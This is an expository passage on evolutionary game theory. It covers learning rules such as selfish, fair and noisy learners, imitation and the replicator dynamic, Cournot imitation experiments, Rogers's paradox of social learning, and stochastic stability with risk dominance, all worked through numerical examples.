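In the models described so far, selection acts on strategies, or people learn which strategy to use. In recent models, selection acts on the rule by which players learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) begins with a "selfish" learner. Her strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From time to time she considers a slightly altered version of it and adopts that version if it would have earned her more against her partner's present strategy.

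McAvoy and colleagues paired such learners, starting with random strategies, in a game where each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Only about 6 percent of 100,000 pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. Each step benefited the player who took it, given what the other was doing, but together the steps left both worse off.

They then replaced one of the two with a learner who cares about efficiency and fairness. She usually adopts changes that raise the partners' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs now reached cooperation, even though the other player was still selfish. If both start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so she begins to cooperate occasionally. By cooperating more after he has cooperated, she eventually makes cooperation his best reply, and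 he learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

When McAvoy and colleagues let the two learning rules compete, the selfish rule won if players changed learning rules about as often as strategies. If learning rules changed much more slowly, so that strategies had time to develop under each rule, the fairer rule regularly displaced the selfish one. Even two fair learners can get stuck in mutual defection in the stag hunt, however, because neither can raise the total payoff alone. A fair learner must also know her partner's payoffs and compare them with her own, but payoffs as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined them cannot be compared between players.

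Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, asked how closely a learner should attend to her own payoffs. In their main model two partners play the same one-shot game many times, and now and then one of them compares her payoff *π* with the payoff *π*′ that her other strategy would have given against the partner's current move. She switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*π*′ − *π*))),

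where *β* is her sensitivity. At zero she switches on a coin toss, and at very high values she switches only when it pays.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection favours greater sensitivity, although average payoffs fall as players become better at finding defection. The result is different in the snowdrift game, where, as in Hawk-Dove, each player does best by doing the opposite of her partner. In one example both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator 0.1.

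Suppose Sheila has a sensitivity of 2 and Bruce one of 16, and she is cooperating while he defects. If she reconsiders, she switches to defection with probability 0.45, although this lowers her payoff from 0.1 to 0. Bruce now also gets 0, and when he reconsiders he will very probably start cooperating to get 0.1. Sheila then gets 1.5, and when she next reconsiders, she gives this up with probability only 0.27. Her erratic behaviour has moved the pair to the equilibrium she prefers. In this example, sensitivity stops evolving at about 5.6.

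In a stag hunt where low effort is risk dominant, the population can split into a sensitive group and an erratic one. Couto and colleagues found that all of these outcomes can also arise when partners choose between tit for tat and constant defection, depending on how much they discount the future. Players in this model know the payoff their other strategy would have given, so their errors come from how they respond to payoffs.

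*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a player who infers other players' preferences, beliefs and strategies from their actions, and values their payoffs only to the extent that they seem to be cooperating in the same way. This player beat existing fixed strategies in an evolutionary competition. It can also cooperate when every game is different, which tit for tat cannot do without some way of recognising what counts as cooperation in an unfamiliar game. This partly answers Gintis's objection about unprecedented encounters, but it assumes a player with a sophisticated understanding of other minds.

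In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Alexandre Morozov of Rutgers University and Alexander Feigel of the Hebrew University found that high levels of cooperation can evolve if individuals are more willing to cooperate with some opponents than with others, for example because of how they look or behave. The players need no shared genes, special population structure or explicit rule of reciprocity, but they must consistently recognise an opponent they have met before. Cooperation does not always win. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a summary from the Hebrew University's British supporters, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One switches to almost complete cooperation and stays there even as selfish mutants keep appearing, while the other collapses into selfishness.

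## From 1988: copying others and trying things out

The strategies in Axelrod's tournaments respond to what a partner did. People also learn from others, such as colleagues in other teams who faced the same choice last week and can say how it went. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers argued that a population may gain nothing, on average, when its members copy one another. Economists soon began to study how copying affects play in games. The answers to both questions depend on exactly how people copy. Theorists describe this with a revision rule, which specifies when a player reconsiders her strategy and how she chooses the next one.

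### From copying to the replicator dynamic

Biologists derived the replicator dynamic from births. The physicist Dirk Helbing, in 1992, and the economist Karl Schlag, in a 1998 article, derived the same equation from copying. Their rule is now called pairwise proportional imitation. Suppose the workers in a large population play the stag hunt every week with new partners, and occasionally one of them reconsiders her strategy. She meets another worker at random and compares the average payoffs of their two strategies. She switches only if the other strategy pays more, with a probability equal to the difference multiplied by a constant *c*, small enough to keep the probability below 1.

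When 70 percent of the workers choose high effort, high effort yields 3.5 on average and low effort yields 3. With *c* at 1/5, a slacker who meets a hard worker switches with probability 0.5/5 = 0.1. Slackers make up 30 percent of the people who reconsider, and 70 percent of them meet a hard worker, so 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 2.1 percent of those who reconsider move to high effort, and nobody moves the other way. This flow of 0.021 is one fifth of the 0.105 that the replicator dynamic gave for the same population, so *c* affects only the speed of the change.

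The general derivation takes a few lines. Let a share *s* of the population use a strategy that pays *u*, and let a share *q* use another that pays *v*. Meetings between a person who reconsiders and a user of the other strategy occur in proportion to *s* × *q* in both directions. If *u* is larger, people flow towards the first strategy at the rate *c* × *s* × *q* × (*u* − *v*), and nobody flows back. If *v* is larger, the same expression is negative and gives the flow away from it. The net flow is therefore *c* × *s* × *q* × (*u* − *v*) in either case. Adding this up over all the other strategies turns the sum of *q* × (*u* − *v*) into *u* minus the average payoff, which gives

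d*s*/d*t* = *c* × *s* × (*u* − average payoff).

The share *s* appears on the right because people meet users of a common strategy more often. In the biological version, it appears because more parents use a common strategy.

The derivation assumes that only a few people reconsider at any moment, so the shares change smoothly. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three processes, including pairwise imitation, that become the replicator dynamic as the time between steps shrinks to zero. When the steps are noticeably long, the three processes behave very differently from one another, even in the simplest games. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) presents a modified form of pairwise imitation that produces chaos in very simple games. Populations that start with different shares can then repeatedly come arbitrarily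 close to each other and separate again, without ever settling.

### Judging a strategy by one result

A worker who talks to a colleague hears about one week, which may have been a lucky one, rather than an average. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, the working paper behind the 1998 article, Schlag (1996) asked how somebody in this position should copy. The worker sees what one other person did and received, remembers nothing from earlier rounds, and knows only the lowest and highest possible payoffs. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the worker's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

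Every such rule involves copying, because an option that a person has neither just used nor just seen may be the worst one available. The rule must also make the net flow between any two options proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Among the rules that meet these conditions and raise expected payoffs the fastest, Schlag recommended switching with a probability equal to the gain she observed divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Under this rule she never copies someone who did worse, and she switches less often than under any equally fast alternative.

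The stag hunt's payoffs run from 0 to 5, so the gain is divided by 5. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) lists two further copying rules that lead to the replicator dynamic. In one, the probability of copying rises with the other person's payoff, and in the other it falls with one's own. The table compares all three with the simplest idea, which is to copy anybody who did better. It assumes that 55 percent of workers choose high effort, which then pays 2.75 on average against 3 for low effort:

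| Probability of switching after a meeting | Slacker who meets a hard worker | Hard worker who meets a slacker | Net push towards high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gain ÷ 5 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| (5 − own payoff) ÷ 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Other person's payoff ÷ 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Always, if the other did better | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

In the top row, for example, 55 percent of hard workers received 5. A slacker with 3 who meets one of them switches with probability 2/5, so a slacker who meets any hard worker switches with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The rules in the first three rows all give a net push of −0.05, which is the difference between the average payoffs divided by 5. These rules therefore move people according to average payoffs, even though nobody observes the averages.

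People who copy anybody who did better move towards high effort even when it pays less on average, because they respond to how often a strategy comes out ahead and ignore by how much. High effort beats low effort whenever a hard worker had a hard-working partner, so it spreads once more than 50 percent of people choose it. Its average payoff is higher only above 60 percent. Schlag's example is a choice between a certain payoff and a gamble. Suppose one option always pays 1 and another pays 5 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth twice as much on average, but its users earn less than the others 60 percent of the time, so a large population ends up choosing the certain 1.

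The rule in the second row requires the least information about other people. A worker who follows it has to see what somebody else did, but not how it turned out, because whether she copies them depends only on her own dissatisfaction. She also has to know that 5 is the best she could get, to tell how dissatisfied to be.

None of these copiers can adopt a strategy that nobody is using. Schlag's population ends up at the best option in use at the start, even if an unused option is better.

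### Testing each strategy once

A player can also learn by trying strategies herself. Under the best-experienced-payoff rule, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1998, a player reconsidering her strategy tries each one once, against a new partner each time. She then adopts the one that gave her the highest payoff, choosing at random if there is a tie. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* compares this rule with pairwise imitation in the lunch game, where the payoff is 1 for meeting at A, 2 for meeting at B, and 0 for missing each other.

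Let a share *x* of the population go to B. The trial of B succeeds with probability *x* and then beats any result from A. Both trials fail with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and she then picks B half the time because the strategies tie at 0. Altogether she chooses B with probability *x* + *x*(1 − *x*)/2. This is more than *x* unless everybody already goes to the same restaurant, so the share that goes to B grows from any starting point between 0 and 1.

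Copiers do not always end up at the better restaurant, B. If only 20 percent of diners go to B, a diner there averages 0.4 and one at A averages 0.8, so under pairwise imitation everybody ends up at A. Testers choose B with probability 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the share at B rises until everybody goes there.

In the stag hunt, testing each strategy once does not, on average, change the share of players who choose high effort. Low effort always yields 3. High effort yields 5 if the partner in that trial also works hard, which happens with probability *x*, and 0 otherwise. The tester therefore chooses high effort with probability *x*, the share already choosing it. If 30 percent work hard, the share stays at 30 percent, apart from chance fluctuations, even though high effort yields 1.5 on average and low effort yields 3. A population of testers can stay at any share, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

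A more careful tester might play each strategy twice and compare totals. High effort wins only if both partners work hard, since 10 beats 6 but 5 does not. She therefore chooses it with probability *x*². Since this is less than *x*, high effort dies out unless everyone starts with it. With three trials each, high effort needs two hard-working partners out of three (10 against 9), and it spreads if more than half the population works hard. As the number of trials grows, the threshold approaches the 0.6 that a worker would calculate from the payoff function, but with only a few trials, the outcome depends heavily on how many she makes.

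A player needs to know little to run a single test. She does not need to observe anyone else, and she only needs to know which result she prefers, not how strongly. But testing exposes her to the results of bad strategies, whereas copiers leave that testing to others.

### Whether another person's payoff is a guide to one's own

Someone who experiments compares her own results with each other, while someone who copies compares hers with another person's and assumes that what worked for that person would also work for her. Schlag builds in this assumption by giving everyone the same payoff distributions. When he extends the argument to games with two roles, people learn only from others in their own role.

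The opportunist described earlier gets 6 from slacking beside a hard-working partner, while an ordinary worker gets 3. Sheila has ordinary preferences, worked hard last week and received 5. She meets an opportunist who slacked and received 6, so she copies him, and the next time she has a hard-working partner she gets 3. The opportunist told her the truth about his week, but it didn't help her because he likes a quiet week more than she does. Comparing 6 with 5 had no clear meaning anyway, since the two payoffs are on different scales. If they had compared money bonuses, the numbers would have made sense, but the comparison would have left out how much each of them minds the effort.

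Different circumstances can mislead a copier in the same way, even when people want the same things. A colleague may do well by slacking because her manager is tolerant. To copy sensibly, a person therefore has to learn roughly who resembles her.

People seem able to allow for differences of this kind. In a 2024 paper, *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Alexandra Witt and colleagues gave people a task in which options that brought one person high rewards tended to bring others high rewards too, but not exactly the same ones. In the model that best described their choices, people treat others' results as evidence about their own rewards, but as noisier evidence than their own results. Someone who learns this way uses others' results to decide what to try, rather than copying them outright or ignoring them.

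### Copying a competitor

Copying can also go wrong among people with the same preferences and circumstances if they copy a competitor. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed this in 1997 for firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Payoffs are now profits in money. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to produce. If each firm produces 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900. This is the Nash equilibrium, usually called the Cournot equilibrium after the economist who analysed such markets in 1838.

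Suppose one firm raises its output to 40. The price falls to 30, so the firm earns 40 × 20 = 800, which is less than before. But its rival earns only 30 × 20 = 600. If the managers copy whoever earned more, the rival also moves to 40, the price falls to 20, and each earns 400. As long as the price exceeds the cost, the firm with the larger output earns more, so the other firm copies each increase. The increases stop when each firm produces 45. The price then equals the cost, and neither firm makes a profit.

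Copying also keeps them there. If one firm cuts its output to 40, the price rises to 15 and it earns 200 instead of nothing, but its rival, still at 45, earns 225. The manager who made the cut sees this and goes back to 45. Vega-Redondo proved that identical firms that copy the most profitable output and very rarely make mistakes spend almost all their time at this competitive outcome. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to a wider class of games, including those in which people share a common resource or spend money competing for a prize.

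A worker who copies a stranger in a large population doesn't affect the stranger's payoff, but a manager who copies a rival changes the market in which the rival did well. Producing 40 earned 800 only while the other firm produced 30. If managers instead watched firms of the same kind in other markets, they would see that a firm producing 40 earned 800 while firms in markets where both still produced 30 earned 900. Nobody would then copy the increase, and the Nash equilibrium would survive.

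Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, found that Vega-Redondo's result depends on the firms being exactly alike. Suppose one of two firms gets a bonus of 50 each round regardless of its output, and both start with an output of 45. If the favoured firm cuts its output to 44, the price rises to 11 and it earns 44 + 50 = 94, while its rival earns 45. The rival's manager copies the cut, thinking that the lower output caused the higher profit, when the bonus did. Repeated small steps like this can lead the firms far from the competitive outcome. If the possible outputs lie close enough together, then in the long run the firms spend some of their time at every output that they could all share.

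### Testing this in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, a study published in 1999, had 120 people run firms in markets of four for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1. In every round a device on the screen allowed each player to change output with probability two thirds. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms maximised their joint profit, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 under perfect competition. The groups differed in what they knew:

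| What the players knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only their own profit | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and a rough description of the market | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and nothing about the market | 138.9 |

Players who understood the market and saw only total output came close to the Cournot equilibrium. When they also saw each rival's profits, which a player needs for copying but not for a best reply, output rose towards the competitive level. Players in the last group produced so much that they lost money in almost every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that these players had not understood the situation, so their output is weak evidence about copying.

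Individual players rarely followed a single rule. Of the 24 who knew everything, 16 moved towards their best reply, but almost always only part of the way, and 6 moved towards the most successful rival. In the four groups where players could work out the others' average output, many drifted towards it.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, an experiment published in 2007, tested whether it matters whom people watch. They had 162 people play for 60 rounds in markets of three, with the markets reshuffled after every round. Each player kept one of three roles, although the roles were identical in their payoffs. Nobody knew the payoff function. Some players saw the results of their rivals in the same market, some saw the results of people with the same role in other markets, and some saw both. Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated players who copied the best result they saw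 80 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random. In this market each firm earns 900 in the Cournot equilibrium and nothing under perfect competition:

| Whose results players saw | Average profit, rounds 31 to 60 | Average profit of simulated copiers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same role elsewhere | 805 | 855 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Rivals in the same market | 605 | 205 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but players who watched their rivals competed far less fiercely than the simulated copiers. In 58 percent of decisions, players either kept their previous choice or copied the best result they had seen. Random choices with the same overall frequencies would have fitted that pattern 35 percent of the time. About a tenth of the players were almost pure copiers. As Schlag's rule implies, people were more likely to copy when the gap between the best payoff they saw and their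 own was larger.

People also copied their direct rivals more than people in the same role elsewhere, although those in the same role were the better guide. As far as they knew, a rival might have had a different payoff function, and copying rivals drives profits down. People may care about not falling behind the person they are playing against, in which case money does not fully measure their payoffs.

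In the experiment with the bonus, Apesteguia and colleagues paid one of three firms an extra 50 points per round in eight groups and nothing extra in seven others. The bonus raised profits by more than 35 percent in simulations but made no detectable difference in the laboratory. Average output per firm was 34.7 with the bonus and 34.1 without it, and the competitive output of 40 was the most common choice in both cases. The theory's exact long-run prediction failed here, but visible rivals still tended to increase competition.

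### What happened after the first fifty rounds

These experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2015, ran 1,200 rounds of four seconds each with 72 people, who could leave their output unchanged by doing nothing. Players saw one another's outputs and profits but did not know the payoff function. They stayed with the same rivals for 400 rounds and then moved to new ones. Customers spent a total of 120 whatever the price, so the firms together earned most by producing the least that the rules allowed, 0.1 each. The table gives the median output per firm:

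| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 6 | 4 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 rounds resembled the earlier experiments. Output then fell past the Cournot equilibrium, and in markets with two firms it came close to the fully collusive level. Median profits in those markets rose from 24 per round in the first 50 rounds to 69 in the last 400, about the most that two firms could earn.

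Friedman and colleagues estimated how strongly players moved towards the highest output in their market, which Vega-Redondo's copiers would choose, and towards the other players' average output. In markets with two firms, the weight on the highest output fell from 0.59 in the first 50 rounds to 0.10 in the last 50, while the weight on the average rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Players also tended to continue a change in output that had raised their profit and to reverse one that had lowered it.

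The numbers from Vega-Redondo's example show how matching supports collusion. Suppose two firms produce 22.5 each and earn 1,012.5 each, the highest equal profit they can earn. If one raises its output to 30, it earns 1,125 for one round. The other then matches it, and both earn 900 until one cuts its output and the other follows. Matching works much like tit for tat, and a player can do it without knowing the payoff function. Friedman and colleagues found no sign that their players learned their best replies. When asked afterwards, with money at stake, very few realised that the Cournot output is the best reply to itself.

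Players faced the same rivals for 400 rounds, so matching had time to work. In Apesteguia and colleagues' three-role experiment, the groups changed every round, so nobody could sustain an understanding with a particular rival. The 400-round experiment therefore does not show that people who watch strangers would also learn to collude.

Competition authorities have often let trade associations publish only industry totals, because they worried that firms could use individual figures to police a cartel. Huck and colleagues concluded from their 40-round experiment that publishing each firm's output and profit would make markets more competitive. The longer experiment complicates that conclusion, because its players had the same kind of information and, after the early rounds, it helped them to collude.

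### Whether copying helps a population

In these markets, copying harmed the copiers because they were competing with one another, but Rogers's 1988 argument concerns people who do not compete. Each wants to find the right behaviour, such as fishing in the best place, in an environment that sometimes changes. The right behaviour gives a payoff of 10 and the wrong one gives nothing. A learner always works out the right behaviour for herself, but learning reduces her payoff by 4, to 6. A copier avoids this loss by adopting the behaviour of a random person from the previous generation. In each generation there is a one-in-ten chance that the environment has changed and made the old behaviour wrong.

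A lone copier among learners is right 90 percent of the time and averages 9, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may date from before a change in the environment. The spread stops when five people in six are copiers, because copiers are then right 60 percent of the time and average 6, the same as learners. The 60 percent can be checked by considering one copier. She copies a learner with probability 1/6 and another copier with probability 5/6, so the person she copies was right with probability 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.6 = 2/3. The environment has stayed the same with probability 0.9, so she is right with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The whole population also averages 6, as it did before anybody copied.

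This result surprised people because humans copy so much and have been so successful. It arises because a learner's payoff in the model does not depend on what anybody else does, and as long as some learners remain, copiers can spread until their payoff has fallen to the same level. Even if copiers could pick out the people who were doing well, the average would not rise, because copiers would become more numerous before the two payoffs met at 6. Copying can raise the average only if it changes what learners get, or if the same person both learns and copies.

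Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that copying does not raise average fitness if people copy only to avoid the effort of learning for themselves, as Rogers had concluded. Average fitness rises if copying makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. This can happen when people learn for themselves if the evidence is clear and copy if it is not, or when each generation improves on what the last one achieved.

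In 2007 Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed the critical social learner, who copies somebody and then learns for herself if the behaviour turns out badly. With the same numbers, and ignoring any loss from the failed attempt, everybody in a population of critical social learners ends up with the right behaviour in every generation. Copied behaviour then fails only after a change, which happens one time in ten, so the average payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6, more than a pure learner or a pure copier can get.

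A player who learns by trying things out needs to know more than a copier does, because she has to recognise a failure, and that requires some knowledge of what a good result looks like. Failure is easy to recognise if the wrong behaviour has a payoff of 0. If the payoff were 5, and she had never received 10 or seen anybody receive it, she could not tell that anything better existed and would have no reason to start learning.

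Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues organised a tournament, with results published in 2010, that tested many combinations of copying and learning. The 104 entries were strategies for surviving in a changing environment with a hundred possible behaviours. In each round an individual could discover a behaviour at random, observe somebody else's, or use one it already knew. The winning entry relied almost entirely on observation whenever it sought new information. Observation worked better than random discovery because individuals mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so anybody who watched them was less likely to pick up a bad one.

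People in laboratory experiments also combine copying with trying things out. Tatsuya Kameda and Daisuke Nakanishi found in 2003 that people who could see others' choices, as well as pay for their own information, earned more than people who had only their own information, contrary to Rogers's conclusion. In a 2025 experiment, Charley Wu and colleagues had people search for hidden rewards in the video game Minecraft, alone or in groups. How much people followed others depended mainly on how well their own search was going, much as in the copying rule based on dissatisfaction. The people who adapted most to their own success also found the most rewards.

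In 2025, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky used Rogers's model to study people who learn from AI systems that have learned from people. One of their concerns is that relying on such systems could weaken people's ability to learn for themselves. In the numerical example, this would raise the cost of learning. If it rose from 4 to 5, learners would get 5, copiers would spread until they also got 5, and everyone would be worse off than if nobody had copied.

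### How people change strategy

The models in this section assume particular revision rules. In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues set out to measure the rule that people use. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, they placed groups of 16 people on a virtual grid, where each person played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. After each round, players could compare their neighbours' choices and earnings with their own. The grid produced many combinations of neighbours and payoffs, so Traulsen and colleagues could estimate how likely people were to change strategy in each situation.

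People were more likely to adopt a neighbour's strategy the more the neighbour had earned compared with them. The estimated probability followed an S-shaped curve, given by the formula Couto and colleagues use. The curve is nearly straight for small differences in payoff, as in Schlag's rule, and flattens for large ones.

It is hard to tell copying from other motives in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects after seeing successful defectors may be copying them or refusing to cooperate with people who exploited her. In 2014, Jelena Grujić and colleagues, including Traulsen, reanalysed these data with data from two other grid experiments. They found no significant evidence that people copied the best neighbour or compared payoffs in pairs. In all three experiments, the players' choices fitted a different rule, in which people are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours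 cooperated in the previous round, and more likely still if they cooperated themselves. Neighbours' earnings had no detectable influence. The evidence that people copy successful strategies is therefore stronger in the market experiments, where players had no better guide than one another's profits, than in games where people have views about fairness.

Traulsen and colleagues also found that players often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, far more often than most models assumed. Similarly, in the market experiment with three roles, between 27 and 42 percent of all decisions, depending on whose results people saw, were switches to an output they had not just seen anybody choose. Players following Schlag's rule never make such switches because they may lower a player's payoff, but a population that only copies never discovers anything new. Many models include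 these switches as occasional mistakes or experiments but assume they are extremely rare.

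## From 1993: rare mistakes and the choice between conventions

Reasoning alone does not determine which of several equilibria a population will play, but models in which people occasionally switch to an unused strategy by mistake can be used to predict it. Without mistakes, the outcome depends on where the population starts, as it did under the replicator dynamic. Once the population reaches a convention, where everybody uses the same strategy, it stays there.

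Evolutionary stability means that a population recovers from a single disturbance. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young argued in 1990 that this isn't enough, because small disturbances never stop and enough of them together can upset any convention. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, worked out which convention a population will play most of the time when disturbances continue.

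### Counting mistakes

In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, everybody in a finite population plays everybody else in each round. Suppose 100 workers play the stag hunt this way. Each week every worker chooses the best reply to what the other 99 did the week before, except that with a small probability *ε* she does the opposite. High effort is the better choice only if more than 60 percent of the others work hard.

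If everyone is slacking, a few mistakes have no lasting effect, because the workers who made them go back to slacking a week later. About 60 workers have to err in the same week before high effort becomes the best reply and everybody adopts it. If everyone is working hard, about 40 mistakes are enough to make slacking the best reply. The probability that 60 given workers all err is *ε*^60, while for 40 it is *ε*^40. Even when *ε* is as large as 1/10, exactly 40 mistakes are more than ten billion billion times as likely as exactly 60, and the ratio grows without limit as *ε* shrinks. The population therefore spends almost all its time slacking, although everyone would get 5 instead of 3 if all worked hard.

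A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. In this example only low effort is stochastically stable, wherever the population starts. Mailath explains that history does not matter because the theory first calculates behaviour over an infinite time and only then makes mistakes rarer.

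Players in Young's model have less information. Each round matches one person from each of several groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each sees only a random part of the record of recent rounds. They play a best reply to what they see, so they resemble fictitious players with a short and incomplete memory. Suppose each worker sees 8 of the last 20 rounds. She slacks if she sees at least four slackers, so she works hard only if she sees at least five hard workers. Four mistakes can therefore end high effort if several workers in a row happen to see all four, while ending low effort takes five. The mistakes can happen in different rounds, as long as they are all still in the record.

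In both models, as in fictitious play, a player needs to know her own payoff function and something about what others have done, but she does not need to know anything about their payoffs.

### Risk dominance

The numbers 60 and 40 come from what a worker loses by acting differently from everyone else. A lone hard worker among slackers gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. A lone slacker among hard workers gets 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2. The threshold of 0.6 is 3/(3 + 2). Because a worker loses more by abandoning low effort alone, low effort is the best reply to a wider range of mixtures, including an even split. This makes it risk dominant, a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. When a game has two strategies, fewer than half the players have to err to establish the risk-dominant convention, and more than half have to err to end it. Young's model and Kandori, Mailath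 and Rob's both lead to this convention in the long run.

The risk-dominant convention can also be the better one. In the lunch game with 100 diners, it takes about 34 mistakes to move the population from restaurant A to B and about 67 to move it back, so the population settles on B, which everyone prefers.

The outcome can also depend on how many people have to cooperate. Mailath raises the payoff from successful high effort to 8 and varies the size of the team, all of whom must work hard for the effort to succeed. If a share *x* of the population works hard, high effort in a team of *n* pays 8*x*^(*n* − 1) on average, against 3 for low effort. In a population of 100, the approximate numbers are:

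| Team size | Share of hard workers needed | Mistakes to leave low effort | Mistakes to leave high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 38 | 62 |
| 3 | 61% | 61 | 39 |
| 5 | 78% | 78 | 22 |
| 10 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

Pairs end up working hard and larger teams end up slacking, although the payoffs are the same and both conventions are equilibria at every team size.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found something similar in 1990, in an experiment where people's earnings depended on the lowest effort in their group. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) call this the classic experiment on coordination games and report that groups above a certain size consistently ended up in the inferior, risk-dominant equilibrium. They add that all the standard models predict this outcome, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them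 describes how people learn.

Rare mistakes may have had little to do with these results. Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, explained experiments of this kind by differences in people's initial beliefs and how those differences affect learning. Suppose each person starts with high effort with probability 0.9. Two people will both start with high effort 81 percent of the time, but 15 people will all do so only 21 percent of the time. In a large group, somebody will probably choose low effort in the first round, and the members will adjust to that without any need for a burst of mistakes.

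*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* reports that people who met new partners at random chose lower effort when effort cost more, even though the higher cost did not change the set of Nash equilibria. Models in which people only imitate or give best replies predicted no difference, but an equilibrium model with some noise in people's choices fitted their average behaviour in the final rounds.

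### How long the long run is

Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised that the long run in their model might be too long to matter. Suppose each of the 100 workers makes a mistake in one week out of ten on average, which is a high rate. If all of them are working hard, the chance that 40 or more make a mistake in the same week is about 3 in a million billion, so high effort would last more than six trillion years on average. With 10 workers, four mistakes in the same week are enough to end high effort, and it lasts about a year and a half on average. Once they are slacking, it takes seven mistakes in the same week to return to high effort, which happens about once in 2,000 years.

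In a large population, then, the convention we observe depends on history. Kandori, Mailath and Rob gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently are very unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time.

Ellison (1993) showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait depends on who meets whom. In one version, players stand in a circle and deal only with the neighbour on either side (Weidenholzer, 2010, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*). Suppose 100 workers are arranged this way. A worker with one slacking neighbour gets only 2.5 on average from high effort, so she slacks too. If two neighbours slack in the same week, each gives the other a reason to go on slacking. Slacking then spreads by one worker in each direction every week and reaches everybody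 within a year. Even if each worker errs only once in a hundred weeks, some pair of neighbours will err together about every two years.

High effort doesn't spread in this way. A worker chooses it only if both neighbours do, so a cluster of hard workers shrinks from its ends. Ending slacking takes at least 50 mistakes, because any two slackers left side by side will spread it again, and this number grows with the size of the circle. Two mistakes are always enough to end high effort. Local contact thus makes the theory's prediction relevant to large populations, but in the stag hunt it also brings the worse outcome sooner.

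Efficient conventions fare better if people can choose whom they interact with. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can move between locations. The neighbours of a slacker then leave instead of slacking themselves, and the population gathers where people work hard. If some people cannot move, both conventions may survive in different places.

How people revise their choices also matters. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied players who meet random partners and copy whoever did best. In the stag hunt, if two workers choose high effort by mistake and happen to meet, they get 5 each, more than anybody else, so others copy them. Players who copy this way end up at the efficient convention because they ignore the hard workers who got 0.

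### Where the mistakes come from

The count of 60 against 40 assumes that everybody errs equally often in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, questioned this assumption. If mistakes are really experiments, people who already get the highest payoff have little reason to make any, while people stuck in a bad equilibrium may experiment in the hope of escaping it.

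Their example is a game with the same threshold as the stag hunt. Suppose slackers err with probability *ε* and hard workers with probability *ε*², so that if a slacker errs once in 100 weeks, a hard worker errs once in 10,000. The probability that forty given hard workers all err is now *ε*^80, which is smaller than the *ε*^60 for sixty slackers, so high effort becomes the stochastically stable convention. In a large population, the prediction reverses whenever hard workers err with probability *ε*^*a*, where *a* is above 3/2, because 40*a* then exceeds 60. It does not reverse if hard workers err half or a tenth as often as slackers, because a constant factor stops mattering as *ε* shrinks.

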